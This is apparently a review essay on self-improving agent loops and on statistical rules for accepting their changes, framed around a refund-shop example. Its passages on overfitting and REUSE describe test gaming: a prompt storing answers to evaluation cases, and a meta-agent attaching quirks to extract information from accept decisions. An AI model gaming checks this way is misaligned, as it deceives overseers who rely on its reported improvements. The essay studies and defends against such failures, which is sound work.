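In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) report the largest rise on a search set. They rewrote the harness of Monet, a Salesforce agent, and kept many versions in an archive. A new version can join the search if its gains over its parent outweigh its losses and the losses stay below a limit. For example, a version that raises the pass rate by 60 points on one task and lowers it by 20 on another has a net gain of 40 points and a loss of 20. The program can also merge versions that solve different tasks.

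The loop searched with Claude Opus 4.8 on 94 tasks from TerminalWorld, another set of command-line tasks. The score on its screening tasks rose from 0.505 to 1.000. The final harness solved 28 of 41 held-out tasks, or 68.3%.

Zhang and colleagues report a gap of 31.7 points between the search score (100%) and the held-out score (68.3%). The two scores come from different tasks, so the gap includes any difference in difficulty. It is better to compare each score with the original harness's score on the same tasks. The original harness solved 25 of the 41 held-out tasks, so the held-out score rose by 7.3 points, or three tasks, while the search score rose by about 50 points. The 50-point rise is still an uncertain measure of fitting, because the loop changed which tasks it used for screening.

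A gain of three tasks could easily be luck. The researchers report a p-value of 0.45, which matches five tasks gained and two lost. If the two harnesses were equally good, seven disagreements would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time. With GPT-5.5, the number of solved tasks rose from 20 to 23, but three of the original harness's runs failed because of infrastructure problems and were counted as unsolved.

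The merged harness solved 28 of the held-out tasks, and four other high-scoring versions from the search solved 24, 25, 26 and 27. These differences are too small to support Zhang and colleagues' view that the merged harness's score is evidence for keeping a varied archive. The unmodified harness did at least as well as two of the four other versions.

DarwinX had a far larger held-out gain on a benchmark of websites. The loop learned from 300 model-written requests graded by a judge, and programs then scored the result on 1,260 separate tasks. Monet's score rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, counting runs that broke the rules as failures, which is too large a change to be due to chance. But Monet was originally a coding agent, and the same GPT-5.5 model scored 86.1% with an existing browser harness, so most of the gain came from bringing an unsuitable harness up to the level of a suitable one. In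 a clinical-records application where Monet already scored 95.8%, it gained less than a percentage point.

Two other DarwinX results use weaker comparisons. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Monet rose from 75.5% to 83.2% with GPT-5.5, but these were the same tasks that guided the search. The new harness also used about four times as many tokens on the six tasks it newly solved, and nobody gave the original harness a matching budget. On SWE-bench Verified, the Terminal-Bench harness scored 84.2% without further changes. The reference harness scored 80.8%, but it was not the original Monet, which would have been the right comparison there too.

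### Improving the same agent twice

A shop would improve its agent more than once, because new kinds of request keep arriving. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether gains last as new tasks arrive. They gave three methods 200 runs each to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks, then added 10 new tasks and gave each method 200 more runs. The methods were Meta-Harness; GEPA, which rewrote only the prompt; and RELAI-VCL, the researchers' own product, which rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do.

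| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 1 | New 10 tasks alone, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never improved | 62.5% | 56.8% | 50% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 70% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 65% | 77.3% |

The researchers' "transfer" score covers all 22 tasks after round 1, so it mixes new tasks with those each method had already practised on. The new-tasks column excludes the practised ones. In that column, only RELAI-VCL's 65% appears in the paper, and the other figures are calculated in the same way from the published scores. Meta-Harness did slightly better than RELAI-VCL on the new tasks, although RELAI-VCL leads in every column that the researchers report.

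GEPA's gain on the search set became a loss elsewhere. Its prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round, and the additions were mostly lessons named after particular tasks. Meta-Harness instead made general repairs, such as handling malformed tool calls and detecting when a command had finished.

In the second round, every candidate from Meta-Harness was worse than the agent it already had, but it installed one anyway, and its final score fell by 9 points. A rule to keep the old agent unless a candidate beat it would have prevented the replacement. This supports the researchers' case for checking old tasks during the search, but they didn't test RELAI-VCL with its check turned off, so the check's contribution is unknown. Each agent attempted each task only twice, and GEPA's loss on the new tasks amounts to three attempts out of 20.

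### Repairs that do not carry over

Failures guide most of these loops. In October 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme case in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, where agents started with no stored experience and learned only from failed runs, without scores or correct answers. Each model worked through tasks it had already failed three times. Three existing methods turned the failures into memories, a skill file or guidance in the harness.

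After an update, the agents could solve some of the tasks it was based on, although they might have solved a few of these on another try anyway. On unseen tasks, they rarely improved and sometimes got worse. On a web forum benchmark, one Qwen model solved 11.1% of the tasks it had previously failed, but its score on held-out tasks fell from 15 of 27 to 13. Agents also showed no lasting gain over a stream of 800 household tasks. Some agents did improve on unseen tasks, including a Qwen model whose score on a shopping benchmark rose from 21.64 to 32.18 with a skill file.

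Many of the lessons were wrong. Human reviewers found that the agent had misidentified the cause of the failure in 31% to 53% of the updates they inspected from Qwen3.5-27B, and in 25% to 39% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. In one household task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps. It then wrote a note for future tasks that described the exhaustive search as a successful strategy.

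Zhao and colleagues then kept only the lessons that the reviewers had confirmed as correct. This modestly improved the agents' success on the original tasks in all five combinations of model, method and benchmark they tried. On new tasks, the agents in four of the five combinations did no better than an agent with no lessons. The correct lessons were often tied to the details of one task.

Learning from successful runs helped much more on new tasks than seeing the official feedback or getting extra turns to investigate a failure. But the successful runs came from a different set of tasks, which the model had solved in all three attempts, so the choice of tasks could explain part of the benefit. A better test would compare successful and failed runs of the same tasks.

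In the Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) examined ACE, a method that adds lessons to an agent's prompt as it works. ACE produced no consistent gain on Toolathlon, a varied benchmark of tool use. Hu then used an automated procedure to audit 74 tasks that agents often failed, and it found faults on the benchmark's side in all 74. In 35 of them, the evidence also supported a fault in the agent.

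Hu audited only Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed, so the audited tasks are likely to include a higher share of faulty ones than the whole benchmark does. Finding a fault in a task also doesn't prove that it caused a particular failure. The audit is still a warning for any loop that concentrates on failures, because in 39 of these tasks Hu did not establish a fault in the agent that a meta-agent could repair.

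### One harness for five kinds of work

Some gains carry over to new tasks. AIDE²'s final agent beat its starting version on four new benchmarks, and *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) found gains on held-out tasks with a loop designed for generality. In this loop, the same model solves the tasks and rewrites its own harness, which begins as 49 lines of code. In each of five rounds, the model sees the full records of 60 tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks, and the loop never reuses a task. The limit on new lines of code falls from 500 in the first round to 100 in the last.

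Xu measured the results on separate tasks from the same five benchmarks and compared them with commercial harnesses, namely Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the GLM models:

| Model | Starting harness | Commercial harness | Evolved harness | Gain over the start, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75 | 58.88 | 59.01 | 5.26 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, average of three runs | 55.69 | 59.56 | 60.64 | 4.95 (1.5 to 8.6) |
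| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18 | 54.33 | 55.12 | 1.93 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47 | 54.77 | 37.24 | −9.23 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

Two of the four models clearly improved, roughly matching harnesses that engineers had built. All three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol gained more than 4.5 points, which makes this the best-replicated positive result among these studies.

On five benchmarks that the loop had never used, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 12.47 points on average. Nearly all of this came from a search benchmark, where the score rose from 34 to 90. The starting harness passed the full output of every command to the model, and 65 tasks crashed because the output was too long. With the evolved harness, which shortened long outputs, the model answered 57 of those 65 correctly. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.58 points, with an interval that included zero.

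GPT-5.6 Sol's gains on the original five benchmarks had a similar cause. Almost all of its new passes were on tasks where its earlier run had crashed or run out of time. For GLM-5.3, however, more than half of the gain came from tasks where it had finished but given a wrong answer.

GPT-5.6 Luna's loss also began with a general repair. The repair kept long conversations within the model's limit by deleting old messages, including customers' requests. The agent then had to search for the missing information, which made its runs longer. Luna treated these searches as pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. By the end, 31% of the agent's runs timed out, up from 6%.

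Gains can also disappear later. When Xu ran two more rounds of GPT-5.6 Sol's loop on a sixth benchmark, its score there rose by 2.54 points, but its average on the first five fell by 2.69. The model had written a new rule that made one category of tasks impossible. The loop replayed 20 old tasks in each round as a safeguard, but none of those the model read before writing the rule came from that category.

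### Why some gains carried over

| Loop | Tasks in the search | How often it ran each task | Change on held-out tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE, three models | 45 from one benchmark | 5 times | 0.0 |
| GEPA, first round | 12 from one benchmark | About 17 times on average | −15 |
| Meta-Harness, first round | 12 from one benchmark | About 17 times on average | +20 |
| Xu's loop, GPT-5.6 Sol | 300 from five benchmarks | Once | +5.0 |
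| Xu's loop, GPT-5.6 Luna | 300 from five benchmarks | Once | −9.2 |

The most convincing explanation is how flawed the starting harness was. DarwinX's browser agent and Xu's 49-line program had basic faults that affected many tasks, so one repair could help on tasks the loop had never seen. In Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks rose from 66.7% to 84.7%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also started with a simple harness, but it already limited how long a command could run, and the older GPT-5.4 solved 72.1% of their held-out tasks with it. A shop that has already spent months engineering its refund agent will therefore probably see less than these headline gains.

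Xu introduced the limit on new code after early runs filled the harness with rules for individual tasks. Using many varied tasks once each should also discourage such rules, because a rule that helps on only one task won't raise the score in the next round. But Meta-Harness transferred well from the same 12 tasks on which GEPA overfitted, so variety isn't essential. The kind of change the meta-agent makes also seems to matter, since repairs to tool handling help on more tasks than advice about a particular puzzle.

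Gains could also carry over better when new tasks resemble the old ones. Hu notes that AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, favours the reuse of experience because its tasks are related and its interfaces recur, while Toolathlon has less of both. Refund requests are closer to AppWorld in this respect. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi note that related tasks can also make it easier for a loop to learn shortcuts that fail once the work changes.

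Nobody, including Xu, has tested these design choices one at a time. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna show that good design choices are not enough if the model misreads its failures. Xu's loop checked only that a new harness ran and stayed within the limits on edits. It never compared the new harness's score with the old one's, so it kept Luna's edits even as they made the agent worse.

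## What must an acceptance rule do to certify a real improvement?

Simply comparing the old and new scores would have caught a loss as large as GPT-5.6 Luna's. Small differences are harder to judge. In the refund shop, the new prompt passed 33 of 50 cases and the old one passed 30. Before installing the new prompt, the shop needs to know how often luck alone would produce such a gain.

Suppose both prompts pass 27 of the cases and both fail 14. Of the other nine, the new prompt passes six that the old one fails, and the old one passes three that the new one fails. If the new prompt were no better than the old one, it would have at most a one-half chance of being the one that passes in each of these nine cases. Nine tosses of a fair coin give at least six heads in 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 130 of the 512 possible sequences, so luck alone would produce a result this good about 25% of the time.

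This calculation is the *sign test*. Luck produces seven or more wins out of nine 9% of the time, so the shop would need eight wins to keep the risk below 5%. The test counts wins and losses because the same difference between two totals can be more or less convincing depending on them. Three wins with no losses and 13 wins with 10 losses both add three passes, but luck would produce a result at least that good 12.5% of the time in the first case and 34% of the time in the second.

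### Three sources of false acceptance

The 5% limit holds for one candidate, tested once, on cases that did not influence how the meta-agent wrote it. Loops usually break all of these conditions. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false acceptances to three sources.

Picking the best of several candidates raises the chance of accepting a useless one. If the meta-agent writes four useless prompts and each independently has a 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is about 19%.

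Another problem is testing over many rounds. If each round tests one useless prompt with a 5% chance of accepting it, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 50 rounds is about 92%. The usual remedy for both problems is to divide the 5% among all the tests. A shop that planned 200 tests would accept a prompt only if the chance of getting its result by luck was less than 0.025%.

That remedy fails when the meta-agent adapts its candidates to earlier results on the same cases. Suppose the old prompt fails 40 of 200 cases, and the meta-agent reads those failures and writes the correct answer to each one into the new prompt. The new prompt wins 40 cases and loses none. A fair coin would land heads 40 times in a row about once in a trillion attempts, so the prompt would pass even if the shop had divided its 5% among a billion tests. The test passes a prompt that is no better on new requests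 because the coin-toss argument assumes that nobody fitted the prompt to the cases.

Real loops rarely overfit to their search sets this blatantly, but many do so more mildly. To keep the acceptance rule from counting overfitting as improvement, the shop can test each candidate on fresh cases or restrict what the meta-agent learns from the old ones.

### An error budget for the whole run

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required a proof that a change would help. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test instead, and limits the chance of error over the whole run. If the limit is 5%, the chance that the loop *ever* accepts a change that doesn't help must be at most 5%.

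The loop treats this 5% as a budget. One way to divide it is to give test number *k* a share of 5%/[*k*(*k* + 1)], so the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. Because 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), the shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the loop runs. Testing four candidates separately in one round uses four shares. A failed or interrupted test also uses its share, so restarting the program doesn't refill the budget.

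The meta-agent can write and screen candidates using any development cases. The program then freezes the chosen candidate and reserves its share of the budget before drawing the cases used to decide whether to accept it. Candidates cannot edit the evaluator or the budget records.

The guarantee depends on fresh evidence for each test. For the refund shop, this would mean new requests with known correct outcomes each time. Wu and colleagues also allow new random draws from a fixed pool, but the certificate then covers only performance on that pool. If the shop drew repeatedly from its 200 cases, the prompt with the 40 stored answers would correctly pass, because it is better on those 200 cases.

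Wu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on an image classifier, with 25,000 random draws per test from a pool of about 50,000 images. The first candidate, produced by continuing training at a lower learning rate, won 3,941 draws and lost 954, so the loop accepted it. On separate images, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The next candidate gained 0.4 points on the development images, but it won 401 draws and lost 405, so the loop rejected it. On the separate images, it gained only 0.04 points. An ordinary 5% test would also have rejected it, so these two decisions show that the procedure runs but not that the budget is useful.

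In simulations with known effects, testing each candidate at the 5% level led to at least one false acceptance in 3% to 4% of runs. The budget reduced this to about 0.2%, but the loops that used it ended with lower performance in all four settings because they missed more real improvements. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, which do much less damage than harmful ones.

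Small improvements become much harder to detect when repeated testing requires a stricter significance level. In a separate calculation with at most 512 observations, Wu and colleagues' test had a 29% chance of detecting one modest improvement at the 5% level, but only a 5% chance at the level allowed for the tenth test. The best possible test would have had about a 15% chance at that stricter level.

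### PACE and the betting test

The sign test requires the shop to decide in advance how many cases to run. If the shop checks the result after every case and stops as soon as the new prompt is far enough ahead, a prompt that is no better has many chances to pass by luck. But stopping early would save money when a prompt is obviously better. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test that stays valid no matter how often you check the results.

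The test works like a series of bets. The program starts with a stake of 1 and bets half its current stake on the new prompt each time the two prompts disagree. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the new prompt is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the expected stake never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The program accepts the prompt as soon as the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the cases run out first.

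With six wins and three losses, the refund shop's stake would end at 1.5⁶ × 0.5³, or about 1.4. Even if all six wins came first, it would peak at 11.4. Eight wins in a row would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

When each bet is half the stake, the stake tends to shrink unless the new prompt wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. PACE will therefore usually reject a prompt that wins 55% of them, however many cases the shop has. With smaller bets, PACE would eventually accept such a prompt, but it would take longer to accept an obvious improvement.

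ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that solved school mathematics problems, using 40 problems to decide whether to accept changes and 120 others to check those decisions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the meta-agent could remove. A loop that accepted every change that raised the score made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% didn't help. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied from run to run. The same loop made 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE made at most one change in three runs with each model.

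When ZayxShawn made the harmful instruction milder, however, PACE gained 14 points and the simpler rule gained 18. The experiments used three to five runs per condition. They edited only prompts, so they don't show how PACE performs on loops that rewrite a whole harness.

PACE's guarantee also applies to only one candidate at a time. It limits the chance of accepting a useless candidate, however often one looks at that candidate's results as they come in. With 50 useless candidates, the loop could still make up to 2.5 false acceptances on average. The proof also doesn't cover candidates written after the meta-agent has seen results on the same cases, a problem ZayxShawn leaves to experiment. The 40 stored answers would pass PACE too, because the stake would reach 20 after the first eight.

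In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) combines PACE's kind of test with an error budget for the whole run, in a system called SEA. "Anytime-valid" means valid at whatever point one stops. SEA records each decision to change the agent and the share of the error budget that decision used. The underlying theorems assume that the data and the evaluator don't depend on the agent, and Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantees hold when they do. On 52 software-repair tasks, SEA solved 28 instead of 24 with one model and 34 instead of 29 with another. These were single runs, and they left out the component that tests harness edits because it took too long, so they provide little evidence about the certificates.

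### How REUSE allows the same cases again

Few teams can label hundreds of new requests for every candidate, so they have to reuse test data. Statisticians worked on this problem well before these loops existed, and two works from 2015 are the usual starting points. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) draws on differential privacy, which limits how much any answer reveals about a single item in a dataset. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt) concerns machine-learning competitions, where entrants test many models on the same hidden data. Its method releases a new score only when a submission is significantly better than the previous best. Both approaches limit what people can learn from the test data, which makes it harder to fit their next attempt to it.

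In September 2026, Sun and colleagues applied this idea to self-improvement loops in a method called REUSE. The meta-agent gets scores and traces from development cases. The program uses a separate evaluation set to decide which changes to accept, and the meta-agent learns nothing about that set except which candidate, if any, the program accepted.

Suppose the meta-agent writes four candidates per round. After round 1, it receives one of five messages: that the program accepted candidate 1, 2, 3 or 4, or that it accepted none. If everything else is fixed, including the development cases, the starting agent and any random numbers the meta-agent uses, each message leads to exactly one set of four candidates in round 2. That gives five possible sets and 20 possible comparisons. The evaluation set determines which comparisons happen but doesn't influence what the candidates contain, so the sign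 test is valid for each comparison.

No one can predict which comparisons the program will make, so it reserves part of the error budget for every comparison it might make. This turns the problem of adaptation into the more familiar problem of running many tests. The meta-agent never sees the evaluation cases, so it can't write a prompt that stores their answers.

Even a decision to accept or reject, with no score attached, reveals a little about the evaluation cases. Sun and colleagues describe a meta-agent that attaches a useless quirk to each small but real improvement. From the acceptances, it gradually learns which quirks happen to raise scores on those cases, then combines them in a candidate that scores well without being any better. REUSE therefore requires stronger evidence after each acceptance.

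To divide the budget, the program first counts the possible histories. Let *K* be the number of candidates per round and *p* the number of acceptances before round *t*. Those acceptances could have happened in any *p* of the *t* − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have been any of *K* candidates. The number of histories is therefore C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ, where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose *p* rounds from *t* − 1. Each history leads to *K* comparisons in round *t*. If α is the error level for the whole run, each comparison gets

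δ = α × 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)] × 1/[(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)] ÷ [C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ⁺¹]

The two fractions after α divide the budget among rounds and among numbers of acceptances, and each adds up to at most 1. The final division shares what is left among all the comparisons, so the sum of δ over every possible comparison is at most α. With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every change the loop accepts over the whole run is a real improvement on the kind of task the cases represent.

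### How large an improvement can it detect?

Splitting the budget so finely makes each test very strict. In the version that Sun and colleagues analyse, half of δ goes to the sign test and half to an estimate of how large the improvement must be at minimum. For large evaluation sets, the smallest improvement that the program can reliably detect is about

√[2*d* × ln(2/δ) / *n*]

where *n* is the number of cases and *d* is the share on which the old and new agents disagree. Take a refund shop with 200 evaluation cases, four candidates per round, a 5% error level and 20% disagreement:

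| Round | Earlier acceptances | Possible histories with that many acceptances | Budget per comparison | Smallest detectable gain (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.003 | 11 points |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0.000002 | 16 points |
| 50 | 5 | About 2 billion | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 28 points |

These are approximations, but the first is close to what the exact test requires. If the prompts disagree on 40 of the 200 cases, the new one must win at least 30 and lose no more than 10, for a gain of at least 10 points.

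The 28-point gain in the last row is impossible if the two agents disagree on 20% of cases, because neither can then be more than 20 points ahead. Passing the exact test would take 55 wins and no losses, but there are only about 40 disagreements. After five acceptances, this shop's loop would reject almost any candidate with that amount of disagreement, however good it was.

Earlier acceptances raise the smallest detectable gain more than earlier rounds do. Fifty rounds without an acceptance raise it by only about five points, because there is only one possible history in which every candidate was rejected. A team using REUSE should therefore combine small improvements on the development cases and submit them together.

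It could also collect more cases. To detect a gain of five points, it would need about 1,000 cases in round 1 and about 6,100 in round 50 after five acceptances. Sun and colleagues prove that the required evidence must grow similarly for one class of acceptance rules, so dividing the budget more cleverly may not help much.

### REUSE in practice

The experiment behind REUSE tuned classifiers, not language-model agents. A Qwen model proposed changes to a program that predicts a type of forest cover from map data. It could change the learning method, its settings and the inputs. Each run lasted 200 rounds with up to eight proposals per round. Sun and colleagues ran every method 30 times with 2,000 evaluation cases and 30 times with 10,000, then used 50,000 held-out cases to check whether each accepted change had really helped:

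| Acceptance rule | False acceptances, 2,000 cases | Final gain in points | False acceptances, 10,000 cases | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest score | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| The same, building on one of the top four versions | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 59 | 6.85 |
| Test each candidate at 5% | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Divide 5% equally among 1,600 tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
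| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 cases, false acceptances fell from as much as 20.7% of all acceptances to 0%. The rule that divided its budget equally also made no false acceptances, although it didn't account for adaptation and let the meta-agent see the scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show that counting histories was necessary to prevent errors.

REUSE found much more improvement than that rule with the smaller set, partly because it had 20,000 development cases. It tested a candidate on the evaluation set only after the candidate had done clearly better on the development cases. In a follow-up with the same settings, it used the evaluation set only about four times per run. Another version, which used the evaluation set in every round, also made no false acceptances, but with 2,000 cases it accepted only one change per run on average. A team without a large development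 set should expect results closer to that version's.

The development cases were not enough on their own, though. In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues reduced them to 500 and let weaker candidates through. Without the final test, the loop wrongly accepted six candidates in ten runs. With it, the loop rejected all nine unhelpful candidates and accepted 47 good ones.

Simply accepting the highest score ended with as much real improvement as REUSE. Most of the simple rule's false acceptances did little lasting harm, since even the worst lowered performance by less than a point and later changes made up for it. A company that cares only about the final classifier could reasonably use the simple rule and run one test on fresh cases at the end. REUSE is more useful when every version goes straight to customers.

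In the follow-up runs with 2,000 cases, the classifiers improved by 6.38 points on average, but REUSE's certificate guaranteed a gain of only 0.74 points. Using REUSE on agents would also take far more computation. Checking 10,000 predictions from a classifier takes little, while testing the contract agent in one run of Wahi's loop took about 45 million tokens.

### Accepting some errors in exchange for more progress

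A guarantee that the loop will probably never make a false acceptance is hard to provide, and many businesses could tolerate a few. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (November 2026), Gao, Qi and Cui proposed a looser guarantee, with a method named TRUST. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that lower performance by at least a chosen amount. In the main experiments, the limits were set so that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes should lower performance by 10 points or more. A change that lowers performance by nine points doesn't count as an error, so a series of them wouldn't violate the guarantee.

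TRUST uses a betting test like PACE's, but the evidence it requires depends on earlier acceptances. It limits the share of acceptances that are errors, so each acceptance leaves room for more errors. With 30 rounds and an even division of the 30% budget, the stake must reach 100 in the first round. After five acceptances it needs to reach only about 17, unless a preset cap keeps the requirement higher. In REUSE, five acceptances raise the requirement. A language model can also assign more of TRUST's budget to promising candidates, and its mistakes don't invalidate the guarantee because the total stays fixed.

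The two methods also treat reused cases differently. REUSE hides the results from the meta-agent and calculates how much the decisions could reveal. TRUST lets the meta-agent see earlier results and assumes a limit on how much reuse can inflate a bad candidate's score. The default setting assumes that a candidate that really loses 10 points will still appear to lose at least 8, on average, on reused cases. Gao and colleagues don't explain how to find the right limit from data. If a prompt contains stored answers to the validation cases, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

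Unlike Sun and colleagues, they tested language-model agents. The agents answered questions and wrote programs, and the loops could edit their reasoning steps, memory and workflow. There were 200 validation cases and 300 test cases for each of three benchmarks. The averages over these benchmarks and two models, with five runs each, were:

| Acceptance rule | Accepted changes that didn't help | Final gain in points |
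|---|---|---|
| Accept every higher score | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, two versions | 0% | 0.0 and 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 |

The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes in total across all their runs. One reason is that they used cruder tests than the sign test or betting. At a level of 2.5%, the simplest test that Wu and colleagues describe would need an observed gain of more than 19 points on 200 cases to accept a change. But the result also confirms that a guarantee for the whole run can keep a loop from accepting changes when it has only a few hundred cases.

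TRUST's advantage in final gain is small. It beat PACE in all six combinations of model and benchmark, but the simple rule of accepting every higher score beat TRUST in two of them, and the averages in the table differ by only about one point. TRUST had a clearer advantage over the simple rule in stability, with the largest fall from an earlier peak averaging 0.05 points instead of 5.0. PACE was similarly stable, so most of this benefit seems to come from testing each change properly, not from how TRUST divides the budget.

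### What a certificate leaves out

The Statistical Gödel Machine, PACE and REUSE test whether a change raises the average score on a certain kind of case. TRUST tests only whether the change does not lower that average too much. Whether a change makes the refund agent better also depends on the labels, the choice of cases and how customers use the agent.

Suppose 20 of the shop's 200 cases wrongly expect the agent to refuse refunds on gifts. A new prompt that refuses all gift refunds could win those 20 cases and lose none, a result that chance would produce about once in a million attempts. The sign test and PACE would both accept the prompt, and so would REUSE in its first round. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that careful error-budget accounting cannot fix a badly chosen objective or contaminated test data.

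The test cases may also differ from what customers ask. With EDGEGEN, an agent nearly doubled its score on model-written airline cases but did slightly worse on human-written ones. A certificate based on the model-written cases could have been valid and still misled the airline.

A new prompt can pass a test on representative cases and still do worse on some kinds of request, because the certificate concerns an average. If the prompt gains 4 points on the 90% of requests that are routine and loses 20 points on the 10% that involve disputes, the average rises by 1.6 points. The sign test also gives every case the same weight, so ten correctly handled small refunds would outweigh one mistaken payment of several thousand dollars. The shop should therefore test disputes and large payments separately.

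Finally, a certificate can go out of date. If the shop changes its refund policy or starts selling abroad, last month's certificate covers only the requests that came in before the change. Somebody has to notice that the old labelled cases no longer fit, and the shop needs new ones.

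## What can no acceptance rule guarantee?

Every certificate in the previous section allows some chance of error, because it relies on a sample of cases. A mathematical proof would remove that chance, and the Gödel machine requires such a proof before any rewrite.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that does its ordinary work while a second part of it searches for a rewrite of the machine's code. This part also searches for a proof that switching to the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Utility could be, for example, the total reward over the rest of the machine's life. If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching, so the proof must show that the rewrite is better than waiting for another one. The rewrite may also replace the proof searcher, so the proof must account for all later rewrites.

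Such a proof needs axioms that describe everything relevant. For the refund shop, they would have to cover:

| Axioms | Refund shop |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the computer's memory |
| Rewards and costs | The value of a correct refund and the cost of a model call |
| Environment | What customers ask and how they react |
| Initial code | The harness and every weight of the language model |
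| Utility | How the shop weighs all of this over time |

Some rewrites would be easy to justify. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which is clearly worth the moment it takes to switch. The shop might prove that saving an order's details after the first lookup gives the same answers as looking them up again. But to prove that a new paragraph about partial returns helps customers, it would need a mathematical description of how customers write and how the model responds, which nobody has.

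Even with unlimited computing power, the machine could not find every improvement. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The proofs also depend on the axioms being right. If the axioms described customers wrongly, a valid proof could justify a harmful rewrite.

A related problem affects agents that act only on what they can prove and want to build successors that do the same. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that such an agent would have to endorse every judgement its successor might make, but it cannot even establish that its own reasoning is sound. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the resulting Löbian obstacle, in which each successor must use a weaker logical theory than the agent that built it. It treats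 the Gödel machine separately because that machine proves statements about expected utility.

Schmidhuber argued for requiring proof because testing can take too long. A machine with one life cannot try out a lifelong plan and then choose another. The refund shop avoids this problem because it can run copies of its agent on short test cases. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* noted that no practical Gödel machine existed yet. Zhang and colleagues called the requirement for proof "impractical" when they built the Darwin Gödel Machine.

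### A candidate that depends on the verdict

An acceptance rule can err by accepting a candidate that isn't a real improvement or by rejecting one that is. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) proves that no automatic rule can avoid both errors for every possible candidate.

Suppose the refund shop had a perfect rule. A programmer could then write a candidate agent that contains a copy of the rule and runs it on the current agent and itself before serving any customers. The candidate's behaviour depends on the answer:

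| Rule's verdict on the candidate | What the candidate does | Rule's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Refuses every valid refund | It accepted a worse agent |
| Reject | Handles every refund correctly | It rejected a better agent |

The rule is wrong whether it accepts or rejects the candidate. The candidate needs access to its own code to run the rule on itself, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that a program with this access exists.

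The proof makes four assumptions:

- The rule is a computer program that always finishes and answers yes or no.
- It has to be right about every pair of programs, including candidates that contain the rule and may run for any length of time.
- An agent's true score depends only on what it does, not on how its code is written.
- At least two achievable behaviours have different scores, with one better than the other.

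Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs do. They also prove that no search can always find an improvement when the meta-agent's list contains one, even though this requires less than judging every candidate correctly. The result holds even if the search can read the code that writes the list. In their counterexample, one candidate works only if the search doesn't choose it, and every other entry is the current agent.

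Several changes to the rule make no difference to the result, while others avoid it:

| Change | Does it avoid the theorem? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Let the rule make random choices, with at most a one-third chance of error | No | A program could calculate the odds of each verdict and always return the likelier one |
| Keep the rule secret | No | The bad candidate still exists, although the meta-agent may be unable to write it |
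| Let the rule remember earlier decisions | No | Some candidate defeats the rule in each state of its memory |
| Allow mistakes in one direction | Yes | A rule that rejects everything never accepts a bad change |
| Ask a person | Yes | The theorem covers only computer programs |
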